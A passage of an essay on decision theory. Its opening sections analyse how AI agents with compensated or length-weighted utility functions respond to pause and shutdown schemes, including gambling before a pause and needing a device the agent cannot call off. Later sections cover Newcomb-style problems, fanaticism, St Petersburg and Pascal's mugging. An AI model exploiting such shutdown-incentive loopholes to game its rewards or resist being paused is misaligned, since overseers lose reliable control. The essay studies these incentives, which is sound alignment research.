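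The result is less obvious for CDT if the credit comes from beliefs the agent held before it chose. Suppose it expected to stay at home, so that the credit is 10. A CDT agent treats this figure as settled, like the contents of Newcomb's box. Buying the ticket and pausing after a loss is then worth 0.000001 × 500,009 + 0.999999 × 10, or about 10.5, which still beats staying at home. An agent that knows itself well will have foreseen this, so it won't have expected to stay at home, and its credit will have been 500,009 all along. (It would then be just as happy to pause at once without a ticket, because it takes the credit as already earned.)

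The same reasoning applies at any odds. If the credit is C and a gamble offers a chance p of a higher score W, then gambling and pausing after a failure is worth pW + (1 − p)C, which is more than C. A CDT agent's expectations about itself are therefore stable only at the highest score it can reach, however unlikely that score is.

An agent's expectations about its own choice don't always settle this easily. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a case in which Death has predicted which of two cities a person will be in tomorrow and will meet them there. A CDT agent in this position wants to flee to the other city if it expects to stay, but wants to stay if it expects to flee. On one version of the theory, it ends up 50.05% confident that it will stay. In the lottery, by contrast, each correction pushes the agent further toward the gamble.

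If the credit comes from beliefs just before the pause, as in quila's definition, an agent that watches the draw still gains nothing by pausing, and the plan is worth 9.5, less than staying at home. Under any of the three theories, the agent needs a machine to pause it before it hears the result. However, an FDT agent compares its options using probabilities that still include the winning worlds. If its designers calculated the credit from those probabilities, the plan would work even if the agent watched the draw, and it would not need the machine.

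FDT clearly changes what an agent like Thornley's does. Such an agent gives each length of life a fixed weight, so it scored 58 in the raffle when early shutdown was tied to losing and 18 when shutdown was unrelated to the draw. Suppose the agent has to send the shutdown signal itself, and doing so lowers its score by 1. If it has updated on its loss, it won't send the signal, so it needs a helper that it cannot call off. An FDT agent would still judge its policy from before the draw, so it would compare 57 with 18 and send the signal.

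| Scoring rule and decision theory | Makes the plan? | Pauses after seeing that it lost? | Needs a device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utility (CDT, EDT, FDT) | No | No | Would not want one |
| Credit from beliefs before the draw (CDT, EDT, FDT) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credit from beliefs just before the pause (CDT, EDT, FDT) | Only with a device | No preference | Yes |
| Fixed weight for each length of life (CDT, EDT) | Only with a device | No | Yes |
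| Fixed weight for each length of life (FDT) | Yes | Yes | No |

The scoring rule therefore determines whether the agent wants the gamble. The decision theory affects only whether the agent can rely on itself to follow through. For quila's utility function, even that rarely matters, because the credit already makes an agent that loses prefer to pause.

### Managing the news

The phrase "managing the news", which Soares and colleagues applied to their compensated agent, goes back to a charge David Lewis made against EDT in 1981. Both faults come from averaging over worlds that meet some condition, but an EDT agent conditions on its own act, while the compensated agent conditions on not being paused. An EDT agent with ordinary utility counts the paused worlds in full and values the plan of pausing after a loss at −0.5, so it doesn't use that plan to make being unpaused good news.

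Soares and Levinstein support Lewis's charge with a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is good news: it means the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

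Suppose 1% of houses are infested. A homeowner who always pays loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and one who always refuses loses $10,000. Paying affects who receives the letter but not who has termites.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, offer a case against EDT that involves no predictor, so EDT's defenders can't object that the predictor is exotic. They also think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for Lewis's charge, because an FDT agent takes one box there without managing the news.

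In their case, captors toss a coin and will torture a prisoner, John, if it lands tails. A light then flashes red or green in each of two rounds. It is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory. John is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

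If he doesn't pay, a red light leaves him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, a red light is weaker evidence of torture, because he might be in the second round after a green light in the first, and one flash of each colour would make torture only 50% likely. His confidence after seeing red is then between 50% and 90%, and an EDT agent who fears torture enough will pay a dollar for that reduction. The coin has already landed and no later choice depends on the light, so paying only makes the signal less alarming.

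Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this calculation relies on a disputed view about how to update when one doesn't know which round it is. They also discuss the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who would reserve the charge for theories that recommend changing one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend the pill, but John still seems to waste his dollar, whatever one calls the mistake.

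### Judging policies without ignoring the odds

A problem called counterfactual mugging offers an easy way to check whether an agent that judges its whole policy from before the draw can ignore the odds, as quila's agent with a perfect pause can. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent 10,000, provided she predicts that it would have paid after tails. The agent learns these rules and that the coin has landed tails.

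EDT and CDT agents keep their money because they have ruled out heads. Judged before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. If the probability of heads is only 0.001, paying is worth 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −89.9, so an agent that judges by policy refuses. The two policies are worth the same when the probability of heads, h, is 1/101, the solution to 10,000h = 100(1 − h). Someone following maximax would pay at any probability above zero, because 10,000 is the best possible result.

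Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss this problem in their paper, but their formula determines the answer. After the agent sees tails, the formula still gives heads its original probability, and the predictor's payment depends on what the agent's procedure does on seeing tails. An FDT agent therefore pays at even odds. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects whole policies, and they say the choice of version matters only in some problems with several agents. Here the agent makes one decision, so both versions give the same answer.

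Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also recommends paying. It selects the policy with the highest expected utility on the agent's prior, and Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of it. Under either theory, whether the agent pays depends on that prior. If the prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, heads has zero probability and the agent keeps its 100.

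Yudkowsky and Soares have an example of their own in which the odds reverse the verdict. A blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts payment. If there is a 0.0009 chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and an FDT agent refuses. If that chance is above 0.001, the agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent pays, but the argument needs something like 0.11%.)

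### The bomb

The weight FDT gives to small probabilities also leads to its most criticised verdict. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines an agent who must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

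EDT and CDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns. It reasons that if its procedure chose Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen that and kept the box empty.

Let L be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. A policy of taking Left costs 10⁻²⁴ × L on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $100, so Left is better as long as L is below 10²⁶. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the same agent would take Right if it valued its life at more than $100,000. If quila's agent and the FDT agent are making mistakes, they are opposite ones, since quila's agent lets one improbable branch determine its whole decision, while the FDT agent gives an improbable branch almost no weight even when it is in that branch.

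MacAskill objects that this breaks a very basic principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what each of its options will bring should take the best one. The person in front of the boxes can see the bomb, so there seems to be no uncertainty left to weigh in an expected utility calculation.

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, replied that the description of the case includes the odds against getting into it. Someone disposed to take Left has a trillion trillion to one chance of saving $100. Demski compares objecting to the bomb to calling a good bet foolish after it has lost. He argues that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that theories should be judged by how well agents do over the whole process.

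The comparison explains what FDT optimises, but it leaves out that the person facing the bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler who has lost can't take back the stake. The two sides disagree about whether a policy that was worth adopting gives someone a reason to act on it when doing so can no longer help.

MacAskill also doubted that anyone should judge choices by a prior. Suppose a person's prior was that she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argued that if she judged by her prior, she should order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy on that prior is to order whichever one she turns out to like. In most situations, the best policy is to respond to evidence in the ordinary way, except when something else depends on how the agent would respond.

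Another commenter found a version of the objection more convincing. If the simulation also saw a bomb, a person looking at the boxes can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right, because nothing happens to a simulation when it stops, but a real person who took Left would burn. UDT can't represent this selfishness because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

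### Disputes about success and about the theory itself

*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes a similar complaint about blackmail. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and will never be in such a position again. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since it is too late to avoid the threat. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

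Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mostly by arguing that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how agents are compared. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but over a lifetime, those who would refuse may do better because they face fewer blackmailers.

FDT agents can do worse even when compared over a lifetime. Schwarz imagines someone whose life would be miserable if he had children, and whose father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A commenter objected that a line of ancestors who all reasoned like this could never have begun. Schwarz answered that the father's choice only has to be likely to match the son's, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in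 such a case.

Schwarz thinks a simpler way to build agents that resist blackmail is to change what they care about. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. Similarly, the compensated agent in the lottery pauses after losing because its utility function makes pausing the better option, whichever decision theory it follows.

MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts and to the kind of person one becomes. It may then be right to become someone who refuses blackmailers, even though each refusal is the wrong act. This keeps Guaranteed Payoffs as a rule for acts, but it may not satisfy people who want a single answer about what to do with the blackmailer's letter.

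Other objections are about whether FDT gives definite advice at all. An FDT agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what follows from such suppositions, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

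MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which systems run the same procedure. A foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of every answer that would normally lack one, and leaves it off the rest. Whether it computes the same function as an ordinary calculator depends on what the minus sign means in that country. Many predictors also don't model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, a predictor could beat chance by asking where people come from. An FDT agent would then apparently take both boxes, even though Newcomb's problem was supposed to motivate the theory.

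Demski agrees that the problem is serious but doubts that CDT avoids it. If an agent is itself a physical computation, supposing that it acts differently also means supposing that a fixed calculation has a different result. In the Scots case, Demski thinks FDT's supporters may not want to take one box against such a weak predictor.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) continued the argument by combining both complaints, that FDT is too vague to recommend anything and that the recommendations its supporters attribute to it are implausible. These complaints apply best to different cases. Bomb includes an explicit simulation of the agent, so FDT's recommendation is fairly clear and the question is whether anyone should accept it. When a predictor relies on nationality, it is unclear what FDT recommends. The pause lottery avoids most of these problems because the only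 prediction involved is the agent's own, and a CDT agent with the same utility function makes the same gamble.

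## The case for taking very small chances of very large payoffs

An agent that gets no credit for pausing takes a long shot only if the prize is large enough to make up for the low odds. But if the agent's utility has no upper limit, some prize is large enough at any odds. Whether taking such long shots is a mistake depends partly on why anyone should maximise expected utility at all.

### What the axioms prove

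The standard argument is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published the proof in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that give known probabilities to various outcomes. It has four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
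- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when both gambles give the same thing otherwise.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Utility here summarizes the agent's choices between gambles. For example, suppose someone prefers a month in Rome to a week there, and a week to nothing. If she is indifferent between a certain week and a 0.7 chance of the month (otherwise nothing), then the week has utility 0.7 on a scale where nothing is 0 and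 the month is 1.

The theorem leaves open how fast utility rises with money or lives, and whether it has an upper limit. Whether there is a limit determines whether the agent is a fanatic. Compare a sure good of utility v with a small probability ε of winning a prize. If utility has no upper limit, some prize has a utility above v/ε, so a chance ε of winning it is worth more than the sure good. If utility is bounded, no prize can make up for a small enough probability, as the first section explained.

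The axioms also rule out maximax. Continuity and independence imply that some chance of a million is exactly as good as a sure 1, and that any smaller chance is worse. But someone following maximax would take the million at any chance above zero. Fanaticism is compatible with continuity because the prize can grow as the odds worsen.

### The St Petersburg game

Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper, the source of the ducat lottery in the first section, also discussed a game that his cousin Nicolaus had devised. In the modern version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, she receives 2ⁿ ducats. Her expected winnings are

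½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without end. Someone who maximised expected ducats would pay any price to play, although half of all games pay only 2 ducats and only one in 512 pays more than 1,000.

Bernoulli's solution makes the value of an extra ducat inversely proportional to one's wealth, so utility is the logarithm of wealth. Taking logarithms to base 2, a prize of 2ⁿ ducats has utility n for a player with no other money. The expected utility of the game is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2, which is the utility of 4 ducats, so she values the game at 4 ducats.

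This works only because the prizes merely double. Suppose instead they are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. Their base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. The economist Karl Menger showed in 1934 that any unbounded utility function has the same problem, since one can always find prizes whose utilities double.

Logarithmic utility therefore leads to fanaticism, but when the prize is money, it has to be absurdly large. A person would give up a sure doubling of her wealth for a one-in-a-million chance at a prize only if the prize multiplied her wealth by more than 2 to the power of a million, a number with about 300,000 digits. But if every life saved counts the same, as in the charity examples from the first section, a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million lives outweighs saving one life for certain.

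### Fifty thousand swaps

A simpler puzzle remains even if one rejects expected utility theory to avoid these results. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God has given a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers another swap. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

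| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | about one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

Beckstead and Thomas put her final chance at less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night. The chance is 1.9 × 10⁻²², about a fifth of that bound.

Each swap looks like an excellent trade, but the whole series looks terrible. There are three ways to respond.

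She can accept the last ticket. If she values years in proportion to their number, every swap multiplies her expected value by 9.99. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting it recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.

She can refuse one of the swaps, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Bounded utility implies this, as do some rules for discounting very small probabilities.

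Or she can say that every ticket is better than the one before it and still deny that the last is better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes, so the theorem no longer applies to her. If she actually prefers the first ticket to the last, the devil can exploit her by offering her old ticket back, less one day, after 50,000 swaps. She accepts, and he can repeat the process, taking another day each time. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think their paradox is a fair reason to take the idea of doing so more seriously.

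*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) uses a similar chain that starts with saving one life for certain. The next option saves 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999, and each later one saves vastly more with a slightly lower probability. The argument assumes transitivity and a premise Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, which is that there is some fixed proportional cut in probability, perhaps a very slight one, that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for. Together they imply fanaticism. Wilkinson concedes that someone might find this conclusion so unattractive that they would readily deny Minimal Trade-Offs to avoid it. The other arguments for fanaticism try to show that this denial is harder to accept than it seems.

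### The price of refusing

Beckstead and Thomas break a swap that someone refuses into steps that are much harder to refuse. Suppose a raffle has a 0.1 chance of setting off a device that saves 1,000 people. A timid theory might hold that this is no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number of people, however large.

Suppose the device is adjusted to save 10,000 people, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. A second adjustment makes it save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each adjustment multiplies the number saved in a successful run by ten, and saves one fewer person if the device malfunctions. After 1,000 adjustments, the device saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if it malfunctions, so the raffle saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with probability 0.099. Anyone who holds the timid view and keeps transitivity must reject at least one of the adjustments.

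Wilkinson gives a different argument. Suppose that a one-in-a-million chance of saving people, however many, is never better than saving ten people for certain. Suppose also that the same chance of saving some number of people, V, is better than saving one person for certain. Multiplying the number of people in both options by ten then changes the verdict, because a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10V people is not better than saving ten for certain. Wilkinson finds this arbitrary, since moral value has no natural unit and the two choices have the same structure.

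Suppose no prize is large enough that a one-in-a-million chance of it beats even the smallest sure good. Then somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one beats even a trivial good at the higher. It seems easier to accept that scale matters. Someone may reasonably think that a risk worth taking with one life at stake is not worth taking with a million, though Wilkinson would ask what makes the larger stakes different in kind.

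Wilkinson's last argument concerns events that nobody can affect. It assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it, including past ones, and it runs as follows:

1. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then for some sure good, say saving one life, and some chance, say one in a million, no prize at that chance is better than the sure good.
2. If one option gives at least as high a chance as another of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some level, it is better. This principle is called stochastic dominance.
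3. If a person is uncertain enough about how much value the past contained, the long shot meets this condition when the prize is large enough. She must therefore prefer the long shot.
4. Adding the same known value to every outcome doesn't change which option is better. Wilkinson calls this Background Independence.
5. So if she learned exactly how much value the past contained, she would judge the long shot no better than saving one life, whatever the figure turned out to be.

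She therefore prefers the long shot now, even though she knows that any answer to her question about the past would make her withdraw that preference. Wilkinson's example is the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to discover. It seems irrational to need years of digging to reach a conclusion she can already predict.

Denying Background Independence doesn't help, because the choice between two charities might then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even if neither charity could affect them.

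The surprising step is the third. Suppose that the past contained between 0 and 10 million units of value, with every amount equally likely, and that saving a life adds one unit. Saving a life for certain adds one in ten million to the chance that the total reaches a given level. The long shot adds one in a million multiplied by the chance that the total would otherwise have fallen short. The long shot therefore raises the chance more for levels above 1 million, while saving a life for certain raises it more for lower levels, which the total would probably have reached anyway.

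The long shot wins at every level only if the uncertainty trails off very slowly in both directions. A Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no average, is enough if its middle half covers at least 2 million units. Wilkinson admits that people may know too much about ancient Egypt to be this uncertain. But the philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for long shots to win even when their chances are as small as one in a billion.

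### The price of accepting

Fanatics have trouble with the St Petersburg game even if they reject expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas start with any payoff and use fanaticism to find a second payoff so large that a ½ chance of it is better than getting the first for certain. They then find a third so large that a ¼ chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers a ½ chance of the second payoff, a ¼ chance of the third, and so on is better than any payoff it could produce.

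If a fanatic holds a ticket for one such game and learns the result of another, independent one, she would rather keep her ticket, whatever the result. That seems to make her ticket better than the other game, but the two games are identical, so neither can be better. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a fanatic must give up one of two very plausible principles. The first is that an option is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible outcomes. The second is that an option is at least as good as another if it would turn out at least as well whatever happened.

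Infinite payoffs make the problem worse. A fanatic prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize to a certain hundred extra years of happy life. An infinite prize is better than that finite one, so she also prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. The same holds for any sure finite good and any chance above zero. With finite prizes, she requires a larger prize as the chance shrinks, but any infinite prize is enough, however small the chance. This violates continuity, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no longer supports her preferences.

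Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is rightly almost sure that infinite value is impossible. It can build a superb but finite utopia or spend its resources looking for a way to create infinite value. If its members were fanatics, they would probably keep funding the research, growing more confident that it would fail but never completely certain. In the nearer term, fanatics might act much like everyone else, since helping later generations to flourish may also be the best way to reach an infinite payoff. Their reasons would still be odd. A fanatic might avoid smoking mainly to live long enough for someone to discover how to give her infinite value, and only in small part to avoid lung cancer.

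Even someone who thinks fanaticism is probably false may have trouble avoiding it. Suppose she is unsure which moral theory is correct, each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, and she does the same overall. Suppose also that she prefers one option to another whenever some theory favours it and none opposes it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of these functions is unbounded, so is the sum, however little weight that function has, unless the theories cancel out. Beckstead and Thomas point out that one could treat this as a reason not to handle moral uncertainty by expected utility, and she could instead follow the theory she thinks most likely.

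### Russell's reply

The Indus Valley argument relies on a principle that Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls Negative Reflection. If one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, then it is not better before one knows the answer. Wilkinson objects that opponents of fanaticism violate this principle, but Russell shows that fanatics violate it too.

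A game like the one above is better than each of its own results. Suppose a second, independent game has the same odds and slightly larger prizes, but each prize is still worse than a ticket for the first game. The second game is better by stochastic dominance. But whichever prize it yields, the fanatic would rather have a ticket for the first game. She therefore prefers the second game while knowing that, once she learns its result, she will wish she had chosen the first. Negative Reflection implies that the second game is not better, which contradicts stochastic dominance.

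So two of Wilkinson's premises, stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection, together imply that fanaticism is false. The argument can't be sound as it stands.

Russell finds a similar problem in an argument by Beckstead and Thomas about distant galaxies. Suppose one option would create a trillion times more happy lives than another, with a trillion times the probability, so it is surely better. Now suppose people may also exist in a distant galaxy, beyond anyone's influence, in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed. Counting all the lives, the choice can then be between a vast population and a much smaller one with a very slightly higher probability. On a timid theory, the vast population is sometimes not better, so the verdict depends on distant people whom nobody can affect.

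The natural principle behind this complaint is Separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell adapts a result by the statisticians Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that Separability can't always hold if only the number of happy lives matters. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and let w be the number it actually creates. We use one extra coin toss to define two more lotteries, X and Y, as follows.

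| Extra coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | w | 1 | 2w − 1 | 2w |
| Tails | w | 2w − 1 | 1 | 2w |

X creates 1 life with probability ½, 3 with probability ¼, 7 with probability ⅛, and so on. W has the same probabilities, but each possible number of lives is one higher, so W is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason. By Separability, W both here and in a distant galaxy is then better than X here and Y there. But if w is the number of lives W creates, both arrangements create 2w lives however the coins land, so neither can be better.

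Separability is consistent with stochastic dominance if it applies only to options with finitely many possible outcomes. With one further assumption about trading value between places, this version still implies fanaticism. The restricted principle is enough for the galaxy case, where each option has only a few outcomes. But Russell asks why anyone should trust it once the general principle has failed, since the reason for believing Separability was that distant events never matter.

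One can repair Wilkinson's argument in a similar way by replacing Negative Reflection with the Sure Thing Principle, the principle that possibilities where two options are equally good don't affect which is better overall. Combined with Background Independence and some other assumptions, this principle leads to fanaticism about gains or about losses.

Russell illustrates the reason with a utility function of −2⁻ⁿ for n happy lives. Its values are −1, −½, −¼ and so on, always below 0, so no prize can be large enough to make the agent fanatical about gains. Adding a million happy Egyptians to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. But if unhappy lives count as negative values of n, ten of them have a utility of −1,024 and thirty have a utility of about −1.07 billion. A one-in-a-million chance of thirty unhappy lives would then be worse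 than ten for certain.

Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. The general principles count against it, the restricted ones count in its favour, and every remaining consistent position is strange. For example, one could keep both Separability and Negative Reflection by supposing that a galaxy can become so full of value that no improvement there would make up for a large loss elsewhere.

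### Rescue at long odds

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives another argument, based on what each person would want. In the paper's example, a volcano threatens two islands, and a rescue boat can head for only one. One person lives on the small island, which the boat is certain to reach. Four live on the large island, which the boat has a one-in-three chance of reaching.

Suppose nobody knows who is on which island, and each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading for the small island gives each person a 1/5 chance of rescue. Heading for the large one gives each person a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance, which is better for all five. If it doesn't matter who is saved, learning the names shouldn't change which choice is better. The captain should therefore head for the large island even when she knows who is where.

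The same reasoning works at any odds. At one in a million, the large island is the better choice if it has more than a million times as many inhabitants as the small one. The argument doesn't assume expected utility theory, and Kowalczyk argues that it should appeal even to people who think individuals may ignore tiny probabilities, because everyone gets a better chance of the same good. But it covers only rescues, and Kowalczyk acknowledges that cases with infinitely many possible people also cause problems for it.

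Tarsney (2024) argues in *Against anti-fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not run in a circle, options should satisfy a minimal dominance principle, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. Tarsney takes this to support only a weak version of fanaticism. Bounded utility is compatible with the third principle if outcomes can always improve, but by ever smaller amounts, so someone who adopts it would have to find the conflict in the other two principles.

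### What repetition can justify

The long-run argument for maximising expected value relies on the law of large numbers. If someone makes the same bet independently enough times, her average result will almost certainly be close to its expected value. "Enough" depends on the odds. With a one-in-a-million chance, 1,000 attempts give only about a 0.1% chance of winning even once:

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001.

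She would need about 693,000 attempts, or roughly 1,900 years at one a day, to have an even chance of winning at least once. To be 95% confident that her average winnings are within 10% of the expected figure, she would need about 400 million attempts.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and not for very long. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when a person is deciding only for herself. But how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed.

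This reply requires the long shots to be independent, and those in Wilkinson's own main example may not be. A donor with $2,000 can pay for bednets that will save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist, but only if the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't. If it doesn't, a million such donations will all fail.

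Repetition also works differently when a gambler stakes the winnings from one bet on the next. Suppose she has a 60% chance of winning each bet at even money. Staking everything each time maximises her expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round and reaches about six times its starting value after ten. But a single loss leaves her with nothing, and her chance of winning all ten bets is only 0.6%.

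In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the long-run growth rate instead. If p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each unit staked, Kelly's rule is to stake the share

p − (1 − p)/b

of one's wealth, or nothing if that is negative. Here the share is 0.6 − 0.4/1 = 0.2. With 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 bets, the gambler's wealth grows about 7.5-fold. Over a long enough series, she will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes any other fixed share.

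Kelly's rule is very cautious about long shots. Someone who maximises expected money would buy the first section's ticket, which costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 2,000,000, but under Kelly's rule she should stake only about one two-millionth of her wealth on it. If she can't buy part of a ticket and has less than about 800,000, buying one lowers her growth rate. However large the prize, she should never stake more than a fraction p of her wealth, which here is one millionth.

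The rule amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, but for a different reason. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that a high growth rate need not be what a person wants. If every ducat is worth the same to her, the bolder bets have higher expected utility, even though they will probably ruin her.

Kelly's reasoning also depends on the winnings from each bet becoming the stake for the next. Lives saved by one donation don't usually fund another donation, so they add up instead of compounding, and the ordinary law of large numbers is the better guide when there are enough independent attempts. The dying person draws only once, so neither argument from repetition helps her decide which of the devil's tickets to keep.

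## Bounded utilities and doubts about huge promises

The dying person knows the odds on every ticket the devil offers her. In a problem called Pascal's mugging, a stranger only makes a promise or a threat, and the agent has to judge how likely he is to carry it out.

Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

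Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story with smaller numbers and a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. It holds ten livres, which Pascal values as much as one happy day. His utility is proportional to the number of happy days, without limit. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The promise is worth 10¹⁸/10¹⁶ = 100 happy days on average and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

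Once Pascal has named a probability, the mugger can always choose a promise big enough to outweigh it. The promise is finite, so the result doesn't come from the mathematics of infinity.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that opposite possibilities might cancel out, since the stranger could also kill the people only if he *gets* the money. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky argued that the possibilities would have to cancel almost perfectly, because with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the slightest difference between the two probabilities would settle the decision. He said he would still sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not satisfactorily explain where the calculation went wrong.

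The mugger can also make his case without claiming magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, he asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions will affect it.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

An expected-utility maximiser can refuse the mugger if its utility is bounded. Suppose the worst possible outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility B. A chance p of any prize, with utility 0 otherwise, is then worth at most pB. The agent will never give up a guaranteed good worth s for a chance below s/B. If s is 1 and B is 1,000, it will refuse any chance below 0.001. A chance of one in 10 quadrillion is worth at most 1,000/10¹⁶, or 10⁻¹³, however many happy days the mugger adds.

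Much smaller chances can still be worth taking if the agent gives up little for them. If it would give up only 0.001, the limit falls to one in a million. A bounded agent can therefore fasten its seat belt for a short drive or spend a little on preventing an unlikely disaster.

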